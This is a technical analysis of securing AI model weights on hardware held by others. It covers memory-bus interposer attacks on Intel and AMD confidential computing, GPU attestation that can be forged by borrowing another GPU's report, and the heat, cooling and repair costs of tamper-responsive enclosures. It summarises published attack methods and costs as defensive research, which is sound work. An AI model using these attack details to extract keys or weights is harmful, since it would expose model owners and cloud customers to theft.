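Google and Amazon design accelerators and run the data centers where customers usually rent them. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, promising a sealed environment that runs its models on TPUs and keeps users' data from Google. Amazon makes a similar promise about its Nitro servers, whose design gives its staff no way to log in to a customer's machine. These promises mainly concern administrators and software. They offer little assurance against an attack in the company's own laboratory, because the company designs the chip, owns the building and controls who can remove a board.

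Some accelerators do most of their work without external memory. Gu and colleagues mention research on confidential computing for Graphcore's IPU, which keeps its working data in SRAM on the processor die. A thief would have no separate memory stack or interposer wiring to probe, and a tamper circuit could clear the SRAM quickly. However, an IPU has less than 1 GB of SRAM, so a model that fits on one H100 would have to be spread across dozens of IPUs, with encrypted connections between them.

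## What protects the server around the package

An H100 has no connector between its die and its HBM where a thief could plug in a device, but the server around the package has many. Weights pass through the server's main memory on their way to the GPU, and that memory is in modules that any technician can unplug. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the server's main processor (CPU) to encrypt this memory. Since 2025, researchers have defeated this encryption with four homemade devices, each costing $1,000 or less.

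### How a CPU encrypts main memory

The CPU encrypts data before sending it to memory, as ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes, so someone who taps the memory bus records the data only as ciphertext. Lee, Jung and colleagues still learned which addresses a protected program was using by watching the bus (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, 2020). The equipment also seemed to be out of most attackers' reach. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

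One weakness of the encryption is that it is deterministic, meaning that repeated data produces repeated ciphertext. If a location can hold only a few possible values, a thief who learns the ciphertext for each one can recognize them later. Weights are hard to read this way because each 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have too many combinations to list. A cryptographic key is a better target because the CPU often handles it in small pieces with few possible values.

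The encryption also lacks freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value the CPU wrote. If an attacker restores old ciphertext or blocks new ciphertext from reaching memory, the CPU decrypts the old data without detecting the problem.

Intel's first version of SGX, a feature that protects part of a program, had a stronger design. It ran on consumer chips and encrypted the same value differently on every write. It covered only 256 MB of memory according to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, or 512 MB according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel dropped this protection on its server CPUs so that encryption could cover a terabyte or more of memory.

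As a rough estimate, suppose the CPU keeps an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block of memory and increases it with every write. The counters take up 32 MB for 256 MB of memory and 125 GB for 1 TB. The CPU cannot hold 125 GB, so most of those counters have to sit in the same exposed memory, where they need counters of their own. One read can then require several. Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the total cost of owning a server.

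### Four attacks on the memory bus

All four attacks use a bus interposer in a memory socket. Two of them target Intel's TDX, which, like AMD's SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Target | Cost of device | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | the key that signs attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | under €50 | access to protected memory |
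| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 in parts | on TDX, a running virtual machine's memory and forged attestation |

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, observes memory traffic without changing it. It recovered an SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes, according to Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes what the CPU reads. KU Leuven says it costs under 50 euros and requires limited contact with the motherboard. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms, which use DDR4, so owners of newer servers could reasonably have hoped their machines were safe.

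In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues recorded memory traffic with old logic analyzers and an interposer they built from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The interposer taps only one memory channel, although Intel requires at least eight memory modules in a server that runs TDX. From an Intel machine that passed every check as fully up to date, they extracted the key used to certify its attestation reports, which let them sign a report for any software on any computer. AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from a hostile hypervisor, but it does not hide traffic on the memory bus, and the team also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on Zen 5.

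The attacker needs control of the kernel to steer the right data onto the tapped module. But one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, and Goodin notes that the attacker never has to reconnect it after the physical attack.

Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop in September 2026. It drops selected memory writes, so the CPU keeps using old data. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first interposer to alter traffic on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Unlike TEE.fail, it runs at the memory's normal speed, so it causes no slowdown that could reveal it.

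In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) switched a victim's Intel TDX virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They then restored the original data, and the victim kept running with a clean attestation status. This attack works only in TDX's default mode. The optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks it, but does not block a second attack, which starts a virtual machine with a backdoor and gives it the attestation measurement of a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited impact on AMD's processors.

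Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel called TEE.fail out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs. Software can help a little by adding a changing 64-bit counter to the data, so that repeated values look different once encrypted. The counter takes up half of each 16-byte block and does not by itself stop an attacker from replaying old data.

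HD Moore, founder of the security company RunZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point." The exclusion suits customers who rent from a well-guarded cloud, but not the owner of model weights on a machine held by a rival or a hostile government.

### Borrowed GPU attestation

In 2023, NVIDIA set a goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory buses "cannot leak data or code". The goal still seems to hold for PCIe, but these attacks defeat it for main memory.

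The failure also affects the GPU's attestation. A careful owner asks for two reports before sending weights, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report. For the GPU's, Chuang and colleagues used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The owner's fresh random number does not expose the substitution, because the GPU in the other computer signs that number. The signature proves that the report is new but not where the GPU is. Goodin explains that the method works because NVIDIA does not tie a GPU's report to the virtual machine using that GPU.

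The team then ran a notebook server and a chat interface for a language model without protection, yet both passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did not need to own a GPU. Impersonating an H100 this way is far cheaper than reading its fuses in a laboratory. Revoking the attested GPU's certificate would not help, since that GPU is genuine and has not leaked its key.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed this. In October 2025 it told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk, and promised details after publication. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) still described GPU attestation as a way to confirm that a GPU is authentic and supports confidential computing, which the borrowed report also confirmed. Newer links in which the CPU checks an attached device, such as AMD's SEV-TIO, could supply the missing tie if servers and software use them.

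If each GPU report named the virtual machine it served, an attacker with a forged CPU report would have to buy a real GPU and attach it to the fake virtual machine. The GPU would work correctly and encrypt its traffic, but the attacker would control the other end of the connection and could read the weights before the GPU received them. Linking the GPU to a virtual machine would therefore protect the weights only if the CPU's report could be trusted.

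### Switches, covers and envelopes

An envelope around the whole server could keep interposers out, but an alarm that detects when the server is opened could provide most of that protection and is much simpler. To fit any of the four devices, an attacker normally has to shut the server down, open the lid and pull out a memory module. By then the weights in the GPU are fading, so the attacker is after whatever the owner loads next, or a permanent key in the CPU. The owner therefore has to stop trusting the machine once the alarm has gone off.

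Many servers already have a chassis-intrusion switch, a contact under the lid that signals the management controller when someone opens the case. The controller usually logs the event and may alert an administrator. The log could expose a rogue technician if the employer reads it, although replacing a memory module is ordinary maintenance and would produce the same entry. The switch would stop none of the four attacks. An operator who is the attacker can clear the log or tape the switch down. The remote owner would not see the alert, and the CPU's attestation report does not record whether the lid has been opened. Flashbots, a company that builds software for blockchains, points out that the report covers the CPU's model, firmware version and starting state, and contains no evidence of where the machine is.

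A Level 3 cover response would stop all four if the attacker came in through the lid. The switch would need a battery, and it would have to erase a secret the server depends on. AMD's processors, like the H100, rely on a secret in fuses, which cutting the power does not erase. A sealed server would therefore need its own identity key in battery-backed memory. The owner would require a signature from that key as well as the CPU's and GPU's reports, and would send no weights to a server that had lost the key.

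Someone who has the server and a workshop can still avoid the switch by cutting through the base or side and working on the memory through the hole. This would be conspicuous in a shared data center, but it requires no rare skill. WireTap and TEE.fail are slightly harder to carry out this way because a cable has to run from the interposer to a recorder during the attack. Battering RAM and DDRop leave only a small board in the socket.

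A Level 4 envelope detects holes made in it, and a memory module would need a large hole to get through a mesh. Two crossed layers with tracks and gaps 5 mm wide would leave no undetected hole wider than 15 mm, which is too small for a hand. On a server the size of the one that Staat and colleagues tested, they would need about 180 meters of conductor, compared with 4.5 kilometers for a single layer with the finer spacing. The coarse mesh would stop the published attacks as originally performed. It would not stop a laboratory that pushed thin wires through a 15 mm hole and soldered them to the motherboard, so an owner worried about laboratory attacks would still want the finer mesh.

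TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that in September 2026, after a researcher used an optical probe to read data from some of AMD's older programmable chips, the company said the attack was outside its threat model and advised customers in high-risk settings to consider tamper-responsive enclosures.

| Attack | Ordinary chassis switch | Level 3 cover response | Level 4 envelope |
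|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail or DDRop, through the lid | at most a log entry | stops it | stops it |
| Any of the four, through a cut in the side or base | no effect | may miss it | stops it |
| Forged CPU report with a borrowed GPU report | no effect | only if the owner checks the server's own key | only if the owner checks the server's own key |
| Software-only attack on the CPU | no effect | no effect | no effect |
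| Any of the four, before sealing | no effect | no effect | no effect |

A thief can buy one server, extract its Intel key at home and use that key to impersonate a sealed server. An envelope helps against this only through the extra key inside it. That key must also sign the owner's connection, or the thief could relay its signature as Chuang and colleagues relayed the GPU's report.

Several attacks from 2026 use only software. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, attacks Infinity Fabric, the internal wiring of AMD's processors. On Zen 5 processors it gave a malicious cloud host access to virtual machines and let the host forge their attestation, with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD had released firmware updates for it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack on the same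 wiring, with much the same results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports taking the root attestation secret from AMD's older Milan processors.

A sealed server could still resist some of these attacks better, for a reason unrelated to its mesh. Fabricked depends on the cloud provider's control of the motherboard firmware. If the maker locked that firmware before sealing the server and accepted only signed updates, the holder would lose that control. FIPS 140-3 does not require this protection, so the owner would have to specify it.

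### Machines prepared before sealing

An envelope protects whatever is inside when it is sealed, including a malicious device. De Meulemeester and colleagues list supply-chain tampering as one way to install DDRop, by adding an interposer or a modified memory module during shipping or setup. The attacker then runs everything from software, so the device could keep working behind a perfect mesh. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until a switch activates its malicious behavior (The Hacker News, 2025), so it would pass a memory check at startup. Sealing the server would also make the device harder to find, because an inspector could not open the case without destroying the keys.

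Inspection just before sealing should catch an extra board in a memory socket. A modified memory module is harder to spot, so soldering known memory chips to the motherboard would be safer than trusting modules from an unknown source. Inspection would not catch an earlier TEE.fail attack, because the attacker could extract the CPU's attestation key, remove the interposer and hand over a server with no foreign parts in it. Whoever seals the server would need to get CPUs directly from the manufacturer and guard them until the envelope is closed.

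The owner also has to know which machines went through that process. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes encrypting a workload and measuring its software from stating who has had custody of the hardware. Existing attestation supplies only the measurement. Some services have added a substitute for the custody statement. Secret Network, a blockchain that stored its master key in SGX, switched to an approved list of machines and stopped admitting new ones. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp has protections that would keep TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, though it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD processor.

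Chuang and colleagues recommend lists of this kind, or proof that a machine is in a secure cloud. Rezabek (2026) describes partial versions at Microsoft and Google, where the provider signs evidence that a machine belongs to it. These help a customer who trusts the provider's building, but not an owner who suspects the provider, because the provider signs the evidence.

The company that seals a server can vouch for the hardware by creating the identity key during sealing and publishing a certificate, so the holder never has to promise anything. The owner then depends on that company's staff, its suppliers and the government it answers to. De Meulemeester and colleagues count legal compulsion among the routes to physical access, and an order served on the company before it seals the servers could affect every one it ships.

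## Passing heat, power and data through a sealed boundary

An envelope around a whole server could keep bus interposers out, but large amounts of heat, electricity and data must pass through it while the server runs. HSM makers have only solved this problem on a small scale. IBM rates the 4770 at a maximum of 23.44 watts, while NVIDIA's B200 draws about 1,200 watts, or 51 times as much. A rack of 72 such GPUs would draw 86 kilowatts before counting its main processors and switches. A Rubin GPU has nearly three times the memory bandwidth of a B300 and very likely draws more power than a B200.

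### Why a larger envelope would overheat

The 4770's heat leaves through the walls of its sealed module, and IBM requires air to flow over the module at 300 feet per minute, or about 1.5 meters per second. The surrounding air can be as warm as 40 °C, and the card stops working at 83 °C. In the warmest air allowed, the module must therefore shed 23 watts with a temperature difference of at most 43 °C, or about 1.8 °C per watt. At that rate, one B200 in the same module would need a difference of 2,200 °C. The 4770 probably runs well below its limit, which would make this estimate too high, but even a tenth of that difference would be too hot for a GPU.

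Enclosing a whole rack instead of a single server would barely reduce the heat shed per square centimeter, because the heat grows about as fast as the surface. Eight B200s in a server case measuring 45 by 76 by 9 cm would shed 1.1 watts per square centimeter, and 72 of them in a rack would shed about 1.0. The 4770 sheds about 0.1, counting both faces.

The mesh makes cooling harder because it usually sits on plastic film, which conducts heat poorly. Campbell, David and colleagues (2018) of IBM warn in their patent *Tamper-proof electronic packages with two-phase dielectric fluid* that tamper sensors may slow heat transfer enough to make components less reliable or limit where a customer can use the device.

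### A sensing layer under the cold plate

A liquid-cooled GPU has a cold plate, a metal block with coolant channels that presses against the package. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a sensing layer could fit between the two if it were very thin and conducted heat very well. The temperature difference across such a layer is

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

where P is the power, d is the layer's thickness, k is the thermal conductivity of its material and A is the area the heat passes through. Suppose a B200 sheds its heat through 16 square centimeters of silicon and the layer is 0.1 mm thick. Ordinary plastic film has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per meter per degree, so the difference would be 375 °C. Alumina, a ceramic with a conductivity of about 25, would need only 3 °C. The 4770 can tolerate plastic because 23 watts spread over 100 square centimeters of the same film need a difference of only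 about 1 °C.

A mesh on a ceramic sheet is therefore thermally plausible, but every extra surface between the chip and the cold plate adds some resistance, and ceramic can crack under the plate's pressure, which would look like an intrusion. IBM has also patented a design without film in the heat path. In *Tamper-respondent assemblies with porous heat transfer element(s)*, Lewison, Buchling Rego and colleagues combine a pressure sensor with a heat-conducting lid that contains a sealed compartment. A drill that pierced the compartment would presumably change the pressure and raise the alarm.

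If the boundary lies under the cold plate, technicians can replace the plate without tripping the alarm, but an intruder can also remove it and press something very cold against the package to preserve the data in HBM. The intruder also starts very close to the chip. A drill moving at 1 mm per second crosses a 0.1 mm layer in 100 milliseconds, and an H100 needs at least 27 milliseconds to overwrite its memory, so the alarm circuit has to react quickly.

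Some designs leave a window in the mesh and run a metal post from the heat sink through it to the chip. For a B200, the window would have to be about 4 cm wide. An intruder could then drill through the post to the back of the silicon without touching the mesh.

### Coolant pipes through the wall

The boundary can instead enclose the cold plate, with coolant flowing in and out through pipes. Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so the pipes can be narrow. If the water warms by 10 °C, eight B200s need about 14 liters per minute, which a pipe with a 14 mm bore can carry at 1.5 meters per second. A rack of 72 would need a bore of about 42 mm.

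Coolant pipes leave two round holes in the boundary that no mesh can cover. A thin tool pushed down a pipe would still have to puncture metal to reach the electronics. The designer therefore has to protect the plumbing as part of the boundary, either by wrapping mesh around every pipe and cold plate or by detecting punctures in some other way. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a barrier in the pipe that lets liquid through, but one fine enough to stop a wire would also slow the coolant and could clog.

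An attacker who has the machine also controls its coolant, and could use near-freezing water to chill the HBM before cutting the power. Stopping the flow would be less useful to a thief, but it could force the server to shut down or erase itself.

### A closed loop behind the wall

Petrie and Aarne also describe a closed loop of coolant inside the boundary, which passes its heat through a heat exchanger at the wall to a second liquid that stays outside. Iceotope's *ip portfolio* already includes a similar sealed module, in which one liquid surrounds the electronics and gives up its heat to another without mixing, though the company designed it for cooling, not security.

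A closed loop leaves no opening in the wall and also slows sudden cooling. Five liters of water inside the boundary would take about 44 seconds to cool by 20 °C, even if the exchanger removed heat at the full 9.6 kilowatts that eight B200s produce. A temperature alarm would have plenty of time to start the erasure.

The exchanger is the weak point. It is compact because it contains many thin metal plates with coolant on both sides, and a mesh over those plates would block the heat. An intruder who took apart the outer half might only have to get through a sheet half a millimeter thick.

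Campbell and colleagues describe a sensor that could protect such a sheet. Their sealed enclosure contains a coolant that does not conduct electricity, partly as liquid and partly as vapor. The liquid boils on the hot chips, and the vapor rises, condenses on cooler surfaces and drips back. As long as the enclosure contains both liquid and vapor but no air, each temperature corresponds to exactly one pressure. The tamper circuit measures the temperature T and the pressure P, calculates the pressure f(T) that the coolant should have, and finds the difference

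r = f(T) − P.

A hole lets coolant out or air in, so P moves away from f(T), and the circuit raises the alarm when r reaches a threshold. Escaping coolant also cools the remaining liquid, so the circuit can raise the alarm if the inside becomes clearly colder than the room. In one version, one tube carries vapor to a condenser outside the enclosure and another returns the liquid. Campbell and colleagues argue that an attack through either tube would disturb the pressure.

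The patent's test would miss some leaks because it looks only for values of r that are too high. Some coolants are below atmospheric pressure at room temperature, so a hole would let air in, raise P and make r negative. A real design would need both an upper and a lower limit on r. An intruder could also work in a chamber filled with the same vapor at the same temperature and pressure, so that a hole would not change the pressure. Campbell and colleagues recommend combining the pressure sensor with a mesh, which would still detect that intruder.

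Filling a whole server this way would be difficult. R134a, one of the coolants that Campbell and colleagues suggest, reaches about ten times atmospheric pressure at 40 °C. It would push outward on a 45 by 76 cm lid with a force equal to the weight of 32 tonnes. A server builder would do better to confine the boiling coolant to pipes and cold plates, monitor its pressure there and cover the flat walls of the case with mesh. Boiling can also circulate the coolant without a pump, which helps because nobody could replace a pump inside a sealed case.

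### Air through a baffle

Air cooling needs much larger openings. Graphcore's *Key specifications* gives a maximum airflow of 850 liters per minute for a 185-watt accelerator card. At the same airflow per watt, eight B200s would need about 44,000 liters per minute. Even at 10 meters per second, this flow would need an intake of about 740 square centimeters, nearly twice the area of the front of a server 9 cm high, and an exhaust of the same size. GSI's *Data Center Liquid Cooling*, a set of technical notes, puts the limit of most air cooling at around 400 watts per processor socket and 20 kilowatts per rack. Manufacturers can exceed the socket limit with taller cases, as they do for the H100.

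The openings would need a baffle, a barrier that lets air through but blocks tools. *Tamper-respondent assembly with vent structure* (Fisher, Long and colleagues, 2018), an IBM patent, describes a small metal plate that sits where two pieces of mesh overlap. Its air passages can turn by more than 90 degrees and branch into dead ends, which would make it hard to push a wire through.

The vent equalizes air pressure. IBM allows the 4770 to be operated or transported at air pressures as low as 550 millibars, about half the pressure at sea level. If a server case were sealed airtight at sea level, the pressure difference would push outward on its lid with a force equal to the weight of about 1.6 tonnes. A trickle of air through the vent would prevent this, but it would be too little to cool a GPU.

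For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight line of sight through it, and a radio sensor to check the foam's exact shape. A fan disrupted the radio system that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested in a desktop computer, and dust would gradually change the foam. An intruder could also search hundreds of square centimeters of foam for a path for a thin plastic probe, and the published radio tests did not cover such probes. An owner who expects the holder to attack should choose liquid cooling.

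### Power and signal wires

Electric power takes less room to pass through the boundary than heat does. At 48 volts, a common supply voltage in AI servers, eight B200s draw 200 amps, which a copper bar 4 mm thick and 10 mm wide can carry. Whoever holds the server can disturb the bar's voltage to cause errors or measure its current to learn what the GPUs are doing. HSMs have the same problem. IBM's data sheet for the 4770 lists protection against side-channel attacks, which include measuring power consumption, but the card's security policy includes no claim of protection beyond what the standard covers.

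A boundary around a server can contain voltage regulators and capacitors that smooth out these disturbances, but a boundary around the GPU package leaves the regulators outside, on the circuit board. The die runs at less than 1 volt, so at 0.8 volts a B200 would draw about 1,500 amps through the boundary, all of it from regulators an attacker can reach.

Signal wires can cross the boundary without leaving a straight hole through it. In Campbell and colleagues' design, the circuit board forms one wall of the envelope and contains layers of mesh. The wires run between two of these layers, then rise into the protected space through vertical connections, which the designer can offset from one another. Grounded metal layers above and below the wires can keep fast signals clean. In one example, the mesh has 68 separate zones, whose wires the designer can connect to bridge circuits.

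The 4770 uses four PCIe lanes, while an H100 uses 16 plus NVLink connections, so a board for a sealed GPU would need many more wires between its mesh layers. A sealed server could send its network traffic over optical fibers, which are thin and do not conduct electricity.

### Encrypting what leaves

Any readable data that crosses the boundary is available to whoever holds the machine, so the server has to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate of what this would cost an H100 using 256-bit AES-GCM, the encryption it already applies to PCIe traffic. AES-256 applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, or roughly 50 operations. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, so

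share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15).

| Connection | Bandwidth | Share of computing power | Dedicated AES circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 4 |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% | 29 |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% | 94 |

The first version of their report mistakenly prints the HBM bandwidth in the PCIe formula, but using 128 GB per second gives the stated 0.5%. The last column assumes that each circuit handles 32 GB per second.

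The percentages are only a rough guide. An H100 reaches its peak speed on 8-bit integers when it multiplies matrices, whereas AES mostly needs table lookups and operations on individual bits. Encryption in software would probably take more of the GPU's computing power than the table suggests, while dedicated circuits would leave that power free. Network cards already have such circuits. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, for example, can handle up to 100 GB per second, so encrypting all of one H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of nine of these cards. NVIDIA evidently considers this acceptable, because Blackwell encrypts NVLink.

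Encryption also adds delay, which the percentages leave out. With AES-GCM, the sender can compute the keystream before the data is ready, then combine it with the data almost instantly. The authentication tag takes longer because it depends on the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending the tag separately, but then the receiver must either wait for it or use the data before knowing whether it is genuine. If the hardware cannot authenticate all traffic, they propose authenticating a random sample. This could expose an attacker who alters a lot of traffic, but secrecy still requires encrypting every byte.

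Sharing keys among sealed units can also make a breach much worse. AI workloads often send the same data to many GPUs, so Petrie and Aarne's protocol gives each sender a single key, which it shares with every approved receiver. An intruder who opened one unit could therefore read everything that its senders sent to anyone under those keys, and could forge their messages. If each sender occasionally signed a summary of its traffic with its private key, the receivers could detect the forgeries, but the eavesdropping would go undetected. Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them, so they have to decrypt it and would need protected enclosures too.

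### Package, card, server, rack or hall

The table compares five possible boundaries. It assumes a mesh with tracks and gaps of 0.1 mm, a package of 6 by 7 cm, a card of 20 by 10 cm, the server case described earlier, a rack of 60 by 107 by 220 cm, and a hall of 30 by 20 by 5 meters with 100 racks. The last column assumes a model spread over eight GPUs.

| Boundary | GPUs | Surface | Mesh track | Traffic to encrypt | Weights lost in one breach |
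|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | 0.008 m² | 42 m | PCIe and NVLink | an eighth of the model |
| Card | 1 | 0.04 m² | 200 m | PCIe and NVLink | an eighth of the model |
| Server | 8 | 0.9 m² | 4.5 km | links to other servers | the whole model |
| Rack | 72 | 8.6 m² | 43 km | links to other racks | up to nine models |
| Hall | 7,200 | 1,700 m² | 8,500 km | links to other sites | every model in the hall |

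Covering a data hall with tamper-detecting mesh would be impractical. Guards, locks and cameras can protect it instead, but the owner may distrust the company that controls them.

A boundary at the package has the smallest surface, and the manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain, but only the chip maker could build it. Petrie and Aarne note that tampering with logic inside it would probably require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. They expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop, because these can use standard rack dimensions and do not have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. However, a larger enclosure has more surface where a designer could make a mistake.

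An earlier proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), places each accelerator in its own enclosure with all of its memory and a secure processor that encrypts data leaving the enclosure. A model's owner could send encrypted weights straight to that processor, so the server's main memory would never hold them in readable form and a bus interposer there would be useless for stealing them.

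The server's CPU would still be outside the boundary, though, and it normally sends the GPU its commands. A hostile CPU could command the GPU to send out the weights as if they were ordinary results. The secure processor would have to recognize and block such commands, which is much harder than encrypting a connection. Sealing the whole server puts the CPU and its memory inside the boundary, which avoids this problem if the owner controls the software.

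For an owner who distrusts the holder, sealing the server is therefore the best compromise among these five options. Only its links to other servers need encryption, and a breach exposes one model instead of nine. In NVIDIA's newest products, however, NVLink joins all 72 GPUs in a rack, so sealing each server separately would leave NVLink cables outside the boundary, where only encryption would protect them. Petrie and Aarne favor layers of protection, and a sensor on the package could help protect a sealed server if an intruder got through its outer wall.

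### Repairs that nobody can make

A technician cannot replace a broken GPU without opening the enclosure and destroying its secrets. If each accelerator has an annual failure rate f, and failures are independent, the chance that all N accelerators still work after t years is

(1 − f)^(N × t).

| Annual failure rate | 1 GPU, four years | 8 GPUs, four years | 72 GPUs, four years |
|---|---|---|---|
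| 1% | 96% | 72% | 6% |
| 2% | 92% | 52% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 81% | 19% | 0.00004% |

These rates are illustrative, and a buyer should replace them with rates from the manufacturer's repair records. Failures may cluster, for example when a cooling fault damages several GPUs at once. Early failures are easier to avoid, because the builder can run each server under heavy load for a few weeks before sealing it and replace any parts that break.

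A rack is still useful after one GPU fails. At a 2% annual failure rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would lose five or six in four years on average, so it would keep about 92% of its capacity if the others could keep running. However, the formula leaves out power supplies, network cards and pumps, and a single failed pump could stop every GPU in the enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators, much as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. At a 2% annual failure rate, a server with nine GPUs has an 85% chance of still having eight that work after four years, compared with 52% if it starts with eight. With ten GPUs, the chance rises to 96%. A rack that starts with 82 GPUs has a 95% chance of keeping 72. The spares would therefore add 25% to the number of GPUs in a server but only 14% in a rack, which is a reason to seal the whole rack rather than each server.

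The spares also take up space and need power, cooling and data connections, and the other GPUs must be able to work around a failed one. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is simpler in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, whose chips form a grid. A failed chip in a grid disrupts the routes between others.

The builder could also repair a server by having it erase its secrets, opening it at the sealing site and fitting a new envelope. The server would then need a new identity key. Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that prevent anyone from disguising tampering as a repair. The builder could help by examining every returned server for signs of attack before replacing parts.

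A sealed server could fail again on its way back to the customer. IBM ships the 4770 in an insulated box with gel packs, because temperatures below −34 °C or above 60 °C in transit can trip its sensors. A sealed server would need similar protection in a much larger box.

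## Sealed servers and accelerators that exist or have been proposed

Private Machines, a company in Brooklyn, sells a complete computer inside a Level 4 envelope. It is the closest product to a sealed AI server, but it has no GPU, and its certificate is valid only while the server board inside stays off. Projects to seal accelerators have mostly produced reports and prototypes. Some researchers would rather guard the building and monitor its network cables, which would be quicker and suit some purposes better.

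### The ENFORCER R1

Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* describes the ENFORCER R1 as a metal box with a smaller metal box inside it. A tamper-sensing membrane completely covers the inner box. The inner box contains a secure microcontroller called the Security Anchor. It stores all the device's keys, and nobody can change its firmware after it leaves the factory. The inner box also has room for one x86 server board with up to four memory modules and five drives. Power and data pass through two ribbon cables.

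The Security Anchor constantly sends a random signal through the membrane and checks the result, so an intruder who cuts a conductor cannot hide the cut by applying a steady voltage to the loose end. The policy does not mention measuring the membrane's resistance or capacitance, so a wire soldered around the spot before drilling might go unnoticed. The microcontroller chip also has its own shield, which triggers the alarm if penetrated.

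On an alarm, the Security Anchor erases a single AES key that protects its other secrets, as IBM's 4770 does. The erasure takes less than a microsecond if the microcontroller's processor is off and 300 microseconds if it is on. The device also clears its working memory and restarts in an error state. Like IBM, Private Machines does not revive a device after an alarm. Anyone standing next to the device can also destroy the keys, though not read them, by cutting a loop of wire outside the box.

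Private Machines also claims protection against some attacks that IBM's policies leave out. The R1 filters the power supply to the server board, and according to the policy, the signal an outsider can measure is 100 to 350 decibels below the board's true power draw. 100 decibels is a factor of 10 billion. The 350 figure must be calculated, because no instrument could detect such a weak signal above its own noise.

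### A certificate for a switched-off server

NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) covers the R1, which meets Level 4 overall according to its policy. However, Private Machines excluded the server board from the standard's requirements, and the board must stay off while the customer relies on the certificate. The command to switch it on requires no login. Switching it on permanently voids the certificate, erases all but three of the device's secrets, and then turns a light outside the box blue.

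The certified device is therefore an HSM with about 800 kilobytes of storage for customers' keys, in a box large enough for a server. The membrane presumably works when the board is running, since the Security Anchor keeps operating, but the certificate provides no evidence of how well the membrane works around a hot computer.

The policy also lists only the Security Anchor's secrets as erased by an alarm. The server board can have 256 GB of memory, which might stay readable for seconds after a power cut, as HBM does. A customer could encrypt the drives with a key that the alarm erases, but would have to ask Private Machines what happens to data in the board's memory.

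Marketing for the product blurs this distinction. *Private Machines*, a partner page from HashiCorp, which makes the key-management program Vault, describes a related model, the ENFORCER SRX1, as the first server certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 4. According to the page, Vault can run inside this certified environment. If the SRX1 relies on certificate 3932, Vault cannot do so, because it would have to run on the server board, and switching on the board voids the certificate. Vault could still use keys that the Security Anchor holds.

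The R1's certificate was due to move to NIST's historical list with the others issued under FIPS 140-2. Its successor, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025), and NIST has since validated it. The entries on these lists do not describe the R2's components, so a buyer should check its security policy to see whether the server board can run without voiding the certificate and whether the box can hold a GPU.

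The R1's permitted parts do not include a GPU. Processors for compact server boards like the R1's typically draw about 100 watts or less, so the R1 is not evidence that a similar envelope could handle a B200, which draws 1,200 watts.

### Apple's tamper switch

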